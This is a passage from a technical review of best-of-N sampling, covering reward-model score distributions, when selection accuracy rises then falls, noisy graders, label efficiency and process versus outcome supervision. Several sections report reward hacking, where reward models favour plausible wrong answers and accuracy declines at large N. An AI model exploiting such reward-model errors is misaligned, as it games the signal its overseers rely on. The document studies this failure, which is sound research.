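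$$\mu_c + \sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n} = \mu_w + \sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n}.$$

Collecting the square roots gives √(2 log n) = (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w − σ_c), and solving for n gives

$$n^{*} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

The exponent contains the square of a ratio, which makes n* extremely sensitive to small differences in spread. For a gap of 1 between the means:

| Difference in spread, σ_w − σ_c | n* |
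|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 7 |
| 0.3 | about 260 |
| 0.25 | about 3,000 |
| 0.2 | about 270,000 |

If the scores a reward model gives to wrong answers are only slightly too spread out, accuracy may never fall at any practical number of samples. If the spread is moderately worse, accuracy may start to fall before ten samples.

The formula gives a leading-order crossover between the two maxima, and the N with the highest accuracy can be somewhere else. To see how far away, consider two invented reward models with Gaussian scores on a problem with p = 0.1. In both, the means are 1 apart and correct answers have a spread of 1. Wrong answers have a spread of 1 in the first model and 1.3 in the second. Numerical integration gives these accuracies:

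| N | Coverage | Accuracy, equal spreads | Accuracy, wrong answers 30% wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 14% |
| 10 | 65% | 29% | 21% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 52% | 20% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 71% | 14% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 83% | 8% |

At two samples the models are less than a point apart. At 10,000 one is right about ten times as often as the other.

For the second model n* is about 260. The accuracy actually peaks between 20 and 30 samples, at just under 22%, and by 260 samples it has already dropped below 18%. The reason is easiest to see from the probability that an answer with score s is correct,

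$$P(\text{correct} \mid s) = \frac{p\,f_c(s)}{p\,f_c(s) + (1-p)\,f_w(s)},$$

where f_c and f_w are the score densities of correct and wrong answers. The accuracy of best-of-N is the average of this probability over the possible values of the top score. In the second model, the probability rises with the score up to 2.45 (measured from the mean of the wrong answers), where it reaches 23%, and falls after that. Accuracy therefore suffers once the top score usually lands beyond 2.45, and no choice of N can lift it above 23%. The crossover formula puts the turning point at a score of 4.33. In general the most trustworthy score is a fraction σ_w/(σ_w + σ_c) of the crossover score, or a little over half when the spreads are similar.

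In the simulations by Yano and colleagues, n* matches the observed peak well for some settings, although they report good agreement in general. With a spread of 1.5 for the wrong answers, accuracy peaks at about 6 to 8 samples, close to the formula's 7. The mismatch grows as the spreads get closer together and n* gets larger. So n* is more useful for explaining why reward models differ so much than for choosing N, although it is also the basis of an early-stopping rule.

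### Equal spreads and the slow fall in error

The equal-spread model in the table is a favourable case, since its accuracy rises towards 100%. But it rises slowly. Let δ be the gap between the means in standard deviations. The approximation of Yano and colleagues then gives an error rate of

$$1 - A_N \approx \frac{1-p}{p}\,\exp\left(-\delta\sqrt{2\log N}\right).$$

The error of a perfect selector is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−Np). For p = 0.1, each additional 6.6 samples halve that error. With the reward model and δ = 1, the error at 100 samples halves by about 1,000 samples and halves again by about 17,500. It falls more slowly than any power of N because the square root of a logarithm grows so slowly. If correct answers have the larger spread, the error falls as a power of N, which is still much slower than exponentially. The exponent is about (σ_c/σ_w)² − 1, apart from factors that change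 more slowly.

The equation should not be taken too literally at small N:

| N | Error from the formula | Error from numerical integration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 105% | 71% |
| 100 | 43% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 17% |

The shape of the predicted error curve is more reliable than its height. For example, the predicted error of 105% at N = 10 is impossible. The maxima of Gaussian samples approach their limiting distribution slowly, and Yano and colleagues measured an average deviation of about 3–4% at N = 32. Their appendix has a second derivation that avoids the extreme-value step and multiplies the error by exp(−δ²/2). This version is more accurate in the limit, but in the example above it gives 26% at N = 100 and 7% at N = 10,000, which is further from the true values than the simpler version.

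The exponential fall under perfect selection also belongs to single problems. Over a test set the hardest problems dominate the remaining error, since easy ones are solved quickly and problems with p close to zero need enormous N. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) makes this precise. If the density of p across problems behaves like c·p^(α−1) near zero, the share of problems without a correct sample falls like

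$$c\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where Γ is the gamma function. With p spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, that share is close to 1/N. So even a perfect selector produces a power law on a benchmark, and a slowly rising benchmark curve is not by itself evidence of a bad reward model.

### Graders that only accept or reject

Some verifiers give a yes-or-no verdict instead of a graded score. Suppose that such a verifier accepts a correct answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f, and that the system returns an accepted answer at random, or nothing if there is none. With a = τp + f(1 − p) for the overall acceptance rate, the success probability is

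$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{a}\left[1-(1-a)^N\right].$$

The term in brackets is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and the fraction in front is the share of accepted answers that are correct. As N grows, the term in brackets approaches 1, so accuracy levels off at τp/a. Suppose 10% of sampled answers are correct (p = 0.1) and the verifier judges both correct and wrong answers with 90% accuracy. Accuracy then levels off at 50%, because the verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones, and wrong answers are nine times as common. Accuracy reaches 43% with 10 samples and almost 50% with 32.

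*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that S_N is within Nf of the value it would have if the verifier never accepted a wrong answer. If f is 0.1%, the loss at 10 samples is at most one percentage point. Wrongly accepted answers therefore have little effect at small N, so testing a verifier at N = 10 gives little information about how it will perform at N = 10,000.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested imperfect verdicts directly. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each of 512 GSM8K questions. The experiment then selected from the same 16,384 solutions with an answer-checking program whose verdicts were flipped at random at different rates:

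| Selector | Accuracy of best-of-32 |
|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% flipped | 21.1% |
| Checks the format only | 21.3% |

The perfect grader picks a correct solution whenever there is one, so its accuracy equals coverage. A grader that is wrong on one verdict in ten scores 24 points lower, losing more than two fifths of the perfect grader's improvement over no selection. The format check is no better than a coin flip, even though it measures a real property of each solution.

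These errors are random and were deliberately added to the grader. A trained reward model makes systematic errors, and may overrate the same plausible-looking mistake every time it appears. Randomly flipping fewer than half of the verdicts can waste samples, but it cannot make accuracy rise and then fall as the number of samples grows.

### The decline after 400 completions

Accuracy can fall when a trained reward model selects from too many samples. Cobbe and colleagues gave their 6-billion-parameter verifier varying numbers of solutions per GSM8K test problem. Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions and then started to decrease. They suggest that a larger set of solutions is more likely to include a wrong one that the verifier scores highly, and that past some point this outweighs the benefit of extra samples. They used 100 solutions in most of their experiments because that captured most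 of the gain with modest compute.

The verifier was trained on 100 solutions per training problem, so a search through several hundred was also more likely to include solutions unlike those it had trained on. A wrong solution that the generator writes once in a thousand attempts will usually be missing from a problem's training samples, so the verifier has had little chance to learn that it is wrong. This would make the verifier's scores less reliable for the highest-scoring wrong answers than for most others. This plausibly explains the decline, but Cobbe and colleagues did not compare the score distributions of correct and wrong answers, so their results don't show whether the spreads met the condition for accuracy to rise and then fall.

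The limit of 400 samples comes from one verifier and one set of easy problems, so it isn't general. The sensitivity of n* suggests that accuracy with another verifier could start to fall at a much smaller or larger number of samples.

### The gap between coverage and selection

Brown and colleagues used an off-the-shelf reward model. Accuracy with all three of their selection methods improved at first, then levelled off at around 100 samples on both GSM8K and MATH. In the abstract, they place the plateau later, beyond several hundred samples. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, kept rising.

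*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the distance between the two the *generation-verification gap*: coverage minus the success rate of the selector. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) recommends reporting a third number as well, the conditional selection accuracy, which is the probability of picking a correct answer given that there is one. It equals accuracy divided by coverage. Applied to the MATH results of Brown and colleagues given earlier, these measures work out as follows for the selection method that improved most:

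| | 100 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 82.9% | 98.4% |
| Accuracy of the selected answer | 40.5% | 41.4% |
| Gap | 42.4 points | 57.0 points |
| Conditional selection accuracy | 49% | 42% |

Between 100 and 10,000 samples, accuracy rose by one point while conditional selection accuracy fell by seven. Conditional selection accuracy could have fallen even if selection got no worse on any particular problem, because the average now includes the problems that gained their first correct sample in this range. These are the hardest problems, with one correct answer among hundreds or thousands of wrong ones.

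Majority voting cannot pick out a rare correct answer, so voting over more samples only makes the same outcome more certain. A reward model could in principle find the rare answer, and most rare correct answers seem to come from valid reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Among the GSM8K solutions that Brown and colleagues read, 12 correctly answered problems that the generator solved at most 10% of the time, and 11 of those used valid reasoning. This is weak evidence for competition mathematics, because the sample is small and GSM8K consists of easy word problems.

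The gap disappears when a program can check the work. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests for the repaired code, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, using the tests to identify the successful fixes. The tests are imperfect, since those for 11.3% of the bugs gave inconsistent results on the same code.

### Newer reward models on the same responses

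The reward model of Brown and colleagues dates from 2024, and with a better one accuracy might have kept rising as the number of samples grew. Yano and colleagues used six reward models that rank near the top of a 2025 leaderboard to score the 10,000 stored responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator, covering MATH, GSM8K, formal proofs and programming contests. To estimate accuracy at a given N, they drew N of the 10,000 responses at random, picked the one with the highest score, and repeated this 1,000 times.

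Yano and colleagues report score statistics for three settings: GSM8K and MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and MATH with Pythia-12B. Correct answers had a higher mean score than wrong answers in all 18 combinations of reward model and setting. Wrong answers had the larger variance in 16 of them, and both exceptions involved Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B. The table compares that reward model with RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, on which they saw reward hacking particularly often. The last column is calculated from these statistics with the turnover formula.

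| Reward model and setting | Gap between means | Variance, correct | Variance, wrong | n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO, GSM8K with Llama | 1.2 | 0.49 | 1.4 | 22 |
| RAMO, MATH with Llama | 1.1 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4 |
| RAMO, MATH with Pythia | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 38 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K with Llama | 3.2 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 55 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH with Llama | 6 | 35 | 22 | none |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH with Pythia | 4.1 | 17 | 15 | none |

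The n* values are only a rough guide because the formula is for a single problem, while these statistics cover a whole setting. However, the values are low for the reward model with frequent declines.

Across individual cases, correct answers had the higher mean but the smaller spread in 71%, which is the Gaussian condition for a rise followed by a fall. Another 18% met the condition for a steady rise, 10% for a steady fall and about 1% for a delayed rise. One might then expect accuracy to collapse at large N. For the four reward models with tabulated accuracies, it did the opposite when averaged over all cases:

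| Reward model | All cases, N = 32 | All cases, N = 8,192 | Hacking cases, highest | Hacking cases, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 16.3% (N = 256) | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 26.1% (N = 512) | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 16.2% (N = 256) | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% (N = 32) | 5.7% |

None of the four averages declined at any step from 32 to 8,192 samples, but even the best of these reward models, Qwen3-8B, gained only about three quarters of a point each time N doubled. Accuracy does decline in the last two columns, which cover only the cases where Yano and colleagues found reward hacking. In those cases, the Skywork models peaked within the measured range at 256 or 512 samples, while RM-RB2 was already falling from 32. Qwen3-4B, whose wrong answers are less scattered on MATH, lost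 the least accuracy.

The two halves of the table are compatible. The 71% applies to the limit of unlimited N, and when the spreads are nearly equal, accuracy may not start to fall until N is far beyond 8,192. Gains on some problems can also hide a fall on others. Cases chosen because they show hacking will always show a decline, so the right-hand columns are better evidence of where the fall begins than of how common it is.

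Results at the largest N also warrant caution, because a draw of 8,192 different responses from a pool of 10,000 contains the pool's top-scored response 82% of the time. Accuracy on a problem then depends mostly on whether that response is correct. A new pool might have a different top response, and repeating the draw 1,000 times from the same pool doesn't average out that variation. The Gaussian assumption is also doubtful for several reward models. On MATH with Pythia-12B, the scores of wrong answers passed a test for normality on 45% of problems for the Llama-based Skywork model but only 9% for Qwen3-8B. Skewed distributions fitted better. Estimating n* requires extrapolating far into the tail, so a modest misfit there could change it a lot.

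The basic finding of Brown and colleagues still holds with different reward models. Yano and colleagues find that the gap to perfect selection often widens with N, and that accuracy in some settings rises and then falls. They chose general-purpose reward models by their rank on a general leaderboard, so the result may be too pessimistic for verifiers trained on mathematics. Other recent results don't settle whether it is. Gan and colleagues tested new PRMs with six generators and found an average best-of-N accuracy of 74.4% for their own and 74.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had more step labels. But each figure is an average over N = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, so it doesn't show whether accuracy was still rising at 128 or had peaked earlier, for example at 32.

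## How accuracy changes with the amount of labelled data

The curves so far show a fixed reward model choosing among increasing numbers of answers. Cobbe and colleagues also kept N fixed at 100 and trained verifiers on different numbers of GSM8K problems. As a baseline, they fine-tuned a generator (continued its training) on written solutions to the same problems and had it answer each test question once.

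With few training problems, the verifier's pick from 100 answers was correct less often than the baseline's single answer, but with enough problems it was correct much more often. The 175-billion-parameter models reached this crossover with fewer problems than the 6-billion-parameter models. The paper's text doesn't state either crossover point, but both are below the full 7,500 problems. The gap between them is uncertain because the curve for the larger verifier comes from a single run, while the others are averages of three.

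### Why verifiers need enough problems

Cobbe and colleagues attribute the verifier's poor accuracy when the training set is small to overfitting, because it memorises the right answers faster than it learns what correct reasoning looks like. Sampling more solutions per problem does little to prevent this, since 500 problems with 100 solutions each supply 50,000 labels but only 500 answers to memorise.

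Two other features of the experiment probably contributed. The generator learned from the same problems as the verifier, so a small training set also meant a weaker generator, which gave the verifier fewer correct solutions to learn from and choose among. The generator also trained for only two passes, compared with 20 for the baseline, and two passes over a few hundred problems may be too few to learn the task. The curve therefore reflects both the verifier's labels and the generator's training.

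*TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter generator on 12.3 million synthetic problems with Python solutions, written by GPT-3.5. The 7,473 GSM8K training problems supplied labels only for the verifier. Using the verifier to choose among 48 answers raised accuracy from 68.2% to 81.5%, above GPT-3.5's 77.4%.

For comparison, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning their 175-billion-parameter model to 80% would take at least 100 times more training data, or around 750,000 problems. This is a loose extrapolation, and the two experiments used different models. Still, a few thousand problems seem to go much further in training a verifier than in teaching a model to solve problems. (GPT-3.5 based its synthetic problems on the GSM8K training questions, so the generator had some indirect help from them too.)

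### More problems or more solutions

Researchers can add labels by collecting more problems, more solutions per problem, more steps or more comparisons. Few experiments change one of these and keep the rest fixed.

In the cleanest test, Lightman and colleagues varied the number of solutions per training problem from 1 to 200. They sampled the solutions from a small generator, trained small reward models on the resulting sets, and used each model to select from 500 answers. Human labels would have cost too much, so their large PRM provided the labels, marking a step as wrong if it assigned more than 20% probability to a negative label. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions per problem, and it was higher with step labels than with answer labels at every number tested.

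They left the effect of the number of distinct problems to future work, including how quickly a reward model overfits to a given set of problems. Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of problems, but their generator changed with it. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, the conventional PRMs were trained on 1,000 to 98,000 examples from PRM800K. Each example is a partial or complete solution with about seven labelled steps, so the number of solutions and the number of labelled steps increased together.

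Survey statistics offers a way to think about the difference. Interviewing five people in one household tells a pollster less than interviewing five strangers, because members of a household resemble each other. If P problems have s labelled solutions each, and labels on the same problem have correlation ρ, the data is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Ps}{1+(s-1)\rho}$$

independent labels. With an invented correlation of 0.1:

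| Problems | Solutions per problem | Labels | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 10 | 75,000 | 39,000 |
| 7,500 | 100 | 750,000 | 69,000 |
| 75,000 | 10 | 750,000 | 395,000 |

Increasing the number of solutions tenfold raises the total by less than a factor of two, and the total can't exceed 75,000 however many solutions are added for the 7,500 problems. These numbers are only an analogy, because the formula describes the precision of an average and training a neural network is more complicated than averaging. But they show why two datasets with 750,000 labels each could differ greatly in usefulness.

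More varied solutions can help even when the problems stay the same. Liu and colleagues sampled training solutions from three stages of the generator's training instead of one, and accuracy rose from 78.9% to 81.5%. They also mixed two sampling temperatures (settings that control how random the generator's choices are). Solutions from the earlier stages were worse on average, but they probably exposed the verifier to a wider range of mistakes. A gain of 2.6 percentage points in one comparison is encouraging but not conclusive.

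### Choosing which solutions to label

Instead of labelling more solutions, researchers can choose more carefully which ones to label. When Lightman and colleagues collected PRM800K, they showed labellers mostly convincing wrong answers. This is an example of *active learning*, in which a model helps decide what to label next. They also tested the idea in a simulation, again using their large PRM as the labeller.

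They first trained a small PRM, the *selector*, on one solution per problem. The selector then scored 1,000 more solutions to each problem. To build a training set with ten solutions per problem, for example, they took the eight highest-scoring solutions with a wrong final answer and the two highest-scoring of the rest, right or wrong. The large PRM labelled these ten, and they trained a new small PRM on the results. They used the same 80:20 split for the larger sets.

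When the selector gives a high score to a solution with a wrong answer, it has missed at least one error, unless the answer key is wrong. Labelling that solution should therefore correct a mistake in the selector's scoring. The remaining 20% kept the data from being almost all wrong solutions.

Lightman and colleagues estimate that this method is about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling solutions at random. This estimate is based only on the number of labelled solutions, not on computation. With ten labelled solutions per problem, the generator produces 100 candidates for each labelled solution.

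The largest set, with 200 solutions per problem, did slightly worse than the trend predicted. The paper's best explanation is that 200 solutions are a large share of a pool of 1,000, which limits how selective the method can be. For example, the 80% rule calls for 160 wrong answers per problem, but a problem that the generator solves 90% of the time has only about 100 in the pool. The method would have to take all of them, including the obvious mistakes.

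Lightman and colleagues also tried repeatedly retraining the selector on all the labels collected so far. The training became unstable for reasons they could not identify, and the resulting reward models were no better. The real PRM800K project, however, retrained its PRM between all ten generations of phase 2. The simulation is therefore evidence for the project's preference for convincing wrong answers, but not for its repeated retraining. The selected PRM800K solutions also did not improve the large ORM when they were added to its randomly sampled training set.

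### Does the factor of 2.6 hold at every size?

Lightman and colleagues got 2.6 by fitting a straight line to accuracy with active learning and another to accuracy without it, then comparing the slopes. Whether a ratio of slopes measures data efficiency depends on the horizontal axis. Let n be the number of labelled solutions per problem. If accuracy is linear in n and both lines start from the same point, then

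$$A_{\text{random}} = a + bn, \qquad A_{\text{active}} = a + 2.6\,bn.$$

In this case, n selected solutions give the same accuracy as 2.6n random ones, at every n. But accuracy cannot keep rising in a straight line, since it can never exceed coverage. Gains from extra data usually shrink, and researchers often plot accuracy against the logarithm of n for that reason. The lines are then

$$A_{\text{random}} = a + b\log n, \qquad A_{\text{active}} = a' + 2.6\,b\log n.$$

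Setting the two accuracies equal gives the number of random solutions that match n selected ones:

$$n_{\text{random}} = C\,n^{2.6}, \qquad C = e^{(a'-a)/b}.$$

The data efficiency is therefore C·n^1.6, which triples every time n doubles. It equals 2.6 at one dataset size and at no other. Suppose that both methods are equally accurate at one solution per problem, so that C = 1:

| Selected solutions per problem | Random solutions needed, linear axis | Random solutions needed, logarithmic axis |
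|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 13 | 66 |
| 10 | 26 | 398 |
| 50 | 130 | 26,000 |

With a logarithmic axis and C = 1, fewer than eight selected solutions per problem would match 200 random ones, a far larger advantage than Lightman and colleagues claim. A constant 2.6-fold advantage would instead produce parallel lines on this axis, with a slope ratio of 1. The horizontal distance between them would show the advantage.

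The text of the paper does not specify whether the fit used a linear or logarithmic scale. Sizes from 1 to 200 would normally go on a logarithmic axis, in which case 2.6 is not a constant multiplier. Either way, 2.6 is a rough estimate for small models with simulated labels, so it does not establish that a team planning to label a million solutions could stop at 385,000 by using active learning.

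### Label quality against quantity

Some labels are wrong, and more data can make up for certain kinds of error. Suppose that a fraction ε of yes-or-no labels are flipped at random. The difference between good and bad steps then shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε, while the random variation stays about the same. As a rule of thumb, n noisy labels are worth

$$(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,n$$

clean ones. With 10% of labels flipped, each label keeps 64% of its value, and with 30% flipped it keeps 16%. By this rule, 860,000 labels with 22% random errors are worth about as much as 264,000 perfect labels.

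The rule does not cover systematic errors. Labels from rollouts often mark a wrong step as correct when the model can easily recover from it, and a larger dataset contains the same kind of error. *SCAN* (2025) describes this noise and the amount of computation required as the two main obstacles to labelling by rollouts.

Zhang and colleagues used datasets of about these sizes in their comparison of label sources. Human labels came first at locating errors, but selection gave a different order. Each PRM chose among eight answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven test sets, including one called Minerva Math:

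| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8, seven sets | Best-of-8, without Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Rollouts, new data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 70.0% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 69.7% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 69.6% |
| Majority voting | none | 66.2% | 70.4% |

The new rollout data ranks first among the label sources, but Minerva Math accounts for two thirds of its lead over human labels. Without that set, the top three label sources are within 0.4 points of each other. Zhang and colleagues write that human annotation performed worst in this test, but in their figures the Math-Shepherd data scored lower. None of the four PRMs beats majority voting on average, so it is hard to justify any of these datasets by its best-of-8 result alone.

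Results were better with 860,000 rollout samples than with 440,000, which the paper cites as evidence that more rollout data helps. The two datasets also differ in their problems and in the models that wrote and completed the solutions, so size may not be the only reason. The comparison between rollout labels and judge labels is cleaner because both use the same 860,000 solutions. The reward model trained on rollout labels scored 0.6 points higher in best-of-N selection, while the one trained on judge labels scored 6.4 points higher at locating errors.

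Better step labels did not lead to better selection, partly because all four PRMs started from the same model and scored each solution by the product of its step scores. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on rollout labels select better using only the last step's score, so the table, if anything, understates how well these PRMs can select in best-of-8.

The other reason is that best-of-N accuracy counts only the final answer. ProcessBench contains 94 solutions to MATH problems that reach the right answer through an error. The PRM trained on human labels located the error in 50% of them, compared with 9.6% for the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data. Best-of-N accuracy doesn't measure this ability, and can even fall if a PRM rejects a flawed solution with the right answer and picks one with a wrong answer.

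Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter rule for rollout labels, which counted a step as correct only if a larger share of its eight rollouts succeeded. Both selection and error location got worse as they raised the threshold. A stricter rule rejects more of the wrong steps that a model can recover from, but it also rejects more sound steps on hard problems, which seems to have done more harm than the first effect did good.

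Zhang and colleagues combined quantity and quality by training their released 7-billion-parameter PRM on a large set of rollout labels filtered by a language-model judge. It reached 67.6% in best-of-8, 1.4 points above majority voting, and an average F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench, against 56.5 with PRM800K. A PRM trained on automatic labels can therefore outperform one trained on human labels for 264,000 samples, although the released PRM also learned from many more problems.

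### What a few thousand step labels can do

*Process Reward Models That Think* reduces the number of labels the most. Its verifier, which writes out a check of each solution, used about 8,000 of the 712,000 step labels available from PRM800K, or 1.1%. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote checks of PRM800K solutions, and the researchers trained the verifier on 1,000 that were not too long, had the right format and agreed with the human label on every step.

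The competing PRM started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, learned from the full set and output only scores, without written checks. On 100 problems from MATH500, the verifier with fewer labels was at least as accurate at every number of samples. In this test, the researchers added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total, which differs slightly from best-of-N. They used plain best-of-N on harder problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where the verifier with fewer labels was more accurate.

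Much of the benefit of the 1,000 examples may have come from teaching the model to finish a check properly. Before fine-tuning, the reasoning models often repeated themselves until they ran out of space, tried to solve the problem from scratch, or gave a verdict in the wrong format. Fine-tuning raised the F1 score of the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) by more than 70 points, but the model probably didn't learn most of its mathematics from 1,000 examples.

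Training the verifier on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000 still clearly improved selection on MATH500. The researchers also built a set of 128,000 checks, filtered only by whether the final verdict matched the answer label. In beam search, where a PRM guides the solution as the generator writes it, the verifier trained on this set did substantially worse than the one trained on the 65,000 checks, which agreed with every step label. A check that passes the looser filter can misjudge several steps and still reach the right verdict, and having twice as many checks did not make up for that.

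### How many responses to generate for each comparison

For general instructions, most reward models learn from comparisons between two responses. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies a common way to choose which responses to compare. A generator writes m responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the training data pairs it with either the worst or a random one of the others. The paper uses N for m, the number of responses per training label, which is unrelated to the number of answers the finished system samples per question.

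The reward model usually learns from these pairs through the *Bradley-Terry* model, which says that a response with reward r beats one with reward r′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(r′−r)). Let F(y) be the share of responses that are no better than y. In a simplified case, where the rejected response is a fresh random draw and no single response is common, the best-fitting rewards differ by

$$r(y) - r(y') = (m-1)\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}.$$

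Between a response at the 90th percentile of quality and one at the 60th, the difference is 0.41 with m = 2, so the better response wins 60% of the time. With m = 16, the difference is 6.1 and the better response wins 99.8% of the time. A larger difference is easier to learn from a few labels because the reward model can make a bigger error without reversing the order of the two responses.

The drawback is that the data covers fewer kinds of comparison. Both responses in a pair come from the worse half only if all m responses do, which has probability 2^(−m). This happens in a quarter of the pairs when m = 2, but in only one pair in 65,536 when m = 16. With m = 16, the reward model is trained on almost no comparisons between two poor responses. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large m when labels are scarce and a small m when they are plentiful.

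They tested this on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of general instructions, with an existing reward model as the judge. Training on 2,048 labels with m = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 labels with m = 2. In simulated data, m = 2 eventually did better, by up to 10 points over m = 8 at 131,072 labels, but on the UltraFeedback prompts it only caught up. Accuracy here is the share of test pairs that the trained reward model orders correctly, so the experiment does not measure how well the models would select the best of many answers.

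A fourfold saving in labels sounds large, but each label requires more work:

| | 2,048 labels, m = 16 | 8,192 labels, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to generate | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Pairwise judgements to find the best | 30,720 | 8,192 |

A knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons to find the best of 16 responses, because every response except the winner has to lose once. Pukdee and colleagues say it takes at most log₂ m comparisons for m responses, which would be four for m = 16, but that is the number of rounds. A person who can spot the best of 16 pictures at a glance may still save time. But if someone has to compare long written answers two at a time, the 2,048 labels would take nearly four times as much work as the 8,192.

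The generator also matters because it determines which responses the judge sees. Pukdee and colleagues changed the mix of responses to GSM8K problems, with m = 4, and tested whether the reward model could tell a correct solution from the highest-scoring wrong one. Accuracy fell when they added more of the best responses and rose when they removed some of the middling ones. They explain that their generator was already strong, so extra high-scoring responses gave the reward model fewer chances to learn to tell correct solutions from plausible mistakes.

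## Process supervision against outcome supervision

Zhang and colleagues found that the source of the step labels had little effect on best-of-8 accuracy. That raises the question of whether selection works better with step labels than with labels on final answers. *Process supervision* means training on judgements of individual steps, and *outcome supervision* means training on the final result. The first two large comparisons seem to disagree. DeepMind researchers found almost no difference in 2022, but OpenAI researchers found a clear advantage for step labels in 2023.

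### Similar answers but different reasoning on GSM8K

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used a 70-billion-parameter language model and varied the supervision of both the generator and the reward model. One generator was trained to imitate the written solutions in GSM8K, which counts as process supervision. Another was prompted with five worked examples and then trained repeatedly on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer, so its supervision came almost entirely from outcomes.

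They drew 96 solutions to each test problem and selected one by majority voting or with a reward model. For the reward model, they weighted each solution's vote by its score and returned the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer. This lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with plain best-of-N. Human raters also read solutions to 200 problems that each model had answered correctly, to estimate the *trace error*, the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step.

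| Generator learned from | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two generators gave wrong answers about equally often, but the one that learned from final answers reasoned badly much more often. In one solution, it reached the right answer by reasoning that a man uses 6 face masks a day, that "there are 2 days in a day", and that he therefore uses 12 masks every 2 days.

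The ORM and the PRM differ very little when used with the same generator, which is the comparison that matters for best-of-N. The PRM's final-answer accuracy is 0.7 points higher, or about 9 of the 1,319 test problems. Its trace error is lower by about 2 problems out of 200, and the raters often disagreed on those 200. The ORM's trace error is 0.6% if both raters must find a mistake and 8.3% if one is enough.

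The labels took very different amounts of work to produce. A final answer takes 1 to 4 tokens per question, while a written solution takes hundreds. For the ORM, a program checked 96 solutions to each training problem, about 683,000 in total. For the PRM, people marked the first major mistake in each solution, which gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions after cleaning.

Because the second set was so small, Uesato and colleagues trained the PRM starting from the finished ORM. The PRM therefore learned from both kinds of label, and the 0.7 points measure what 1,560 annotated solutions added to an ORM. The experiment doesn't show how well a PRM would do if trained on step labels alone.

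The ORM's predictions also agreed with the human step labels more often than with the answer labels it was trained on (85% against 77%). Some disagreement with the answer labels is unavoidable, because a correct early step doesn't show whether a later one will be wrong. But the result was similar for the last step alone. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than computing the final answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer.

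### The large comparison on MATH500

Lightman and colleagues built their large reward models from GPT-4 and drew up to 1,860 samples per problem. With all 1,860 samples, the process reward model (PRM) chose a correct solution to 78.2% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model (ORM) and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM led at every N, and its lead grew as N increased.

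A lead of 5.8 points is 29 problems out of 500. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.7 points. The two selectors choose from the same samples, so the standard error should be smaller than that, and the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

Lightman and colleagues also divided the problems into five groups by how often the generator solved them, and the PRM outperformed the ORM in all five. In the easiest group, the ORM's accuracy fell slightly as N grew, while the PRM's did not. Extra samples helped most in the hardest group. In one hand-picked example, the problem was to find the value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The generator got it right in 0.1% of its attempts, about two of the 1,860, and the PRM ranked a correct solution first.

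The comparison cannot isolate the effect of step labels, because the two training sets differed in several other ways. The active learning behind PRM800K probably helped the PRM. The ORM benefited from ten times as many solutions, but some of its labels were false positives.

### Three kinds of label on the same solutions

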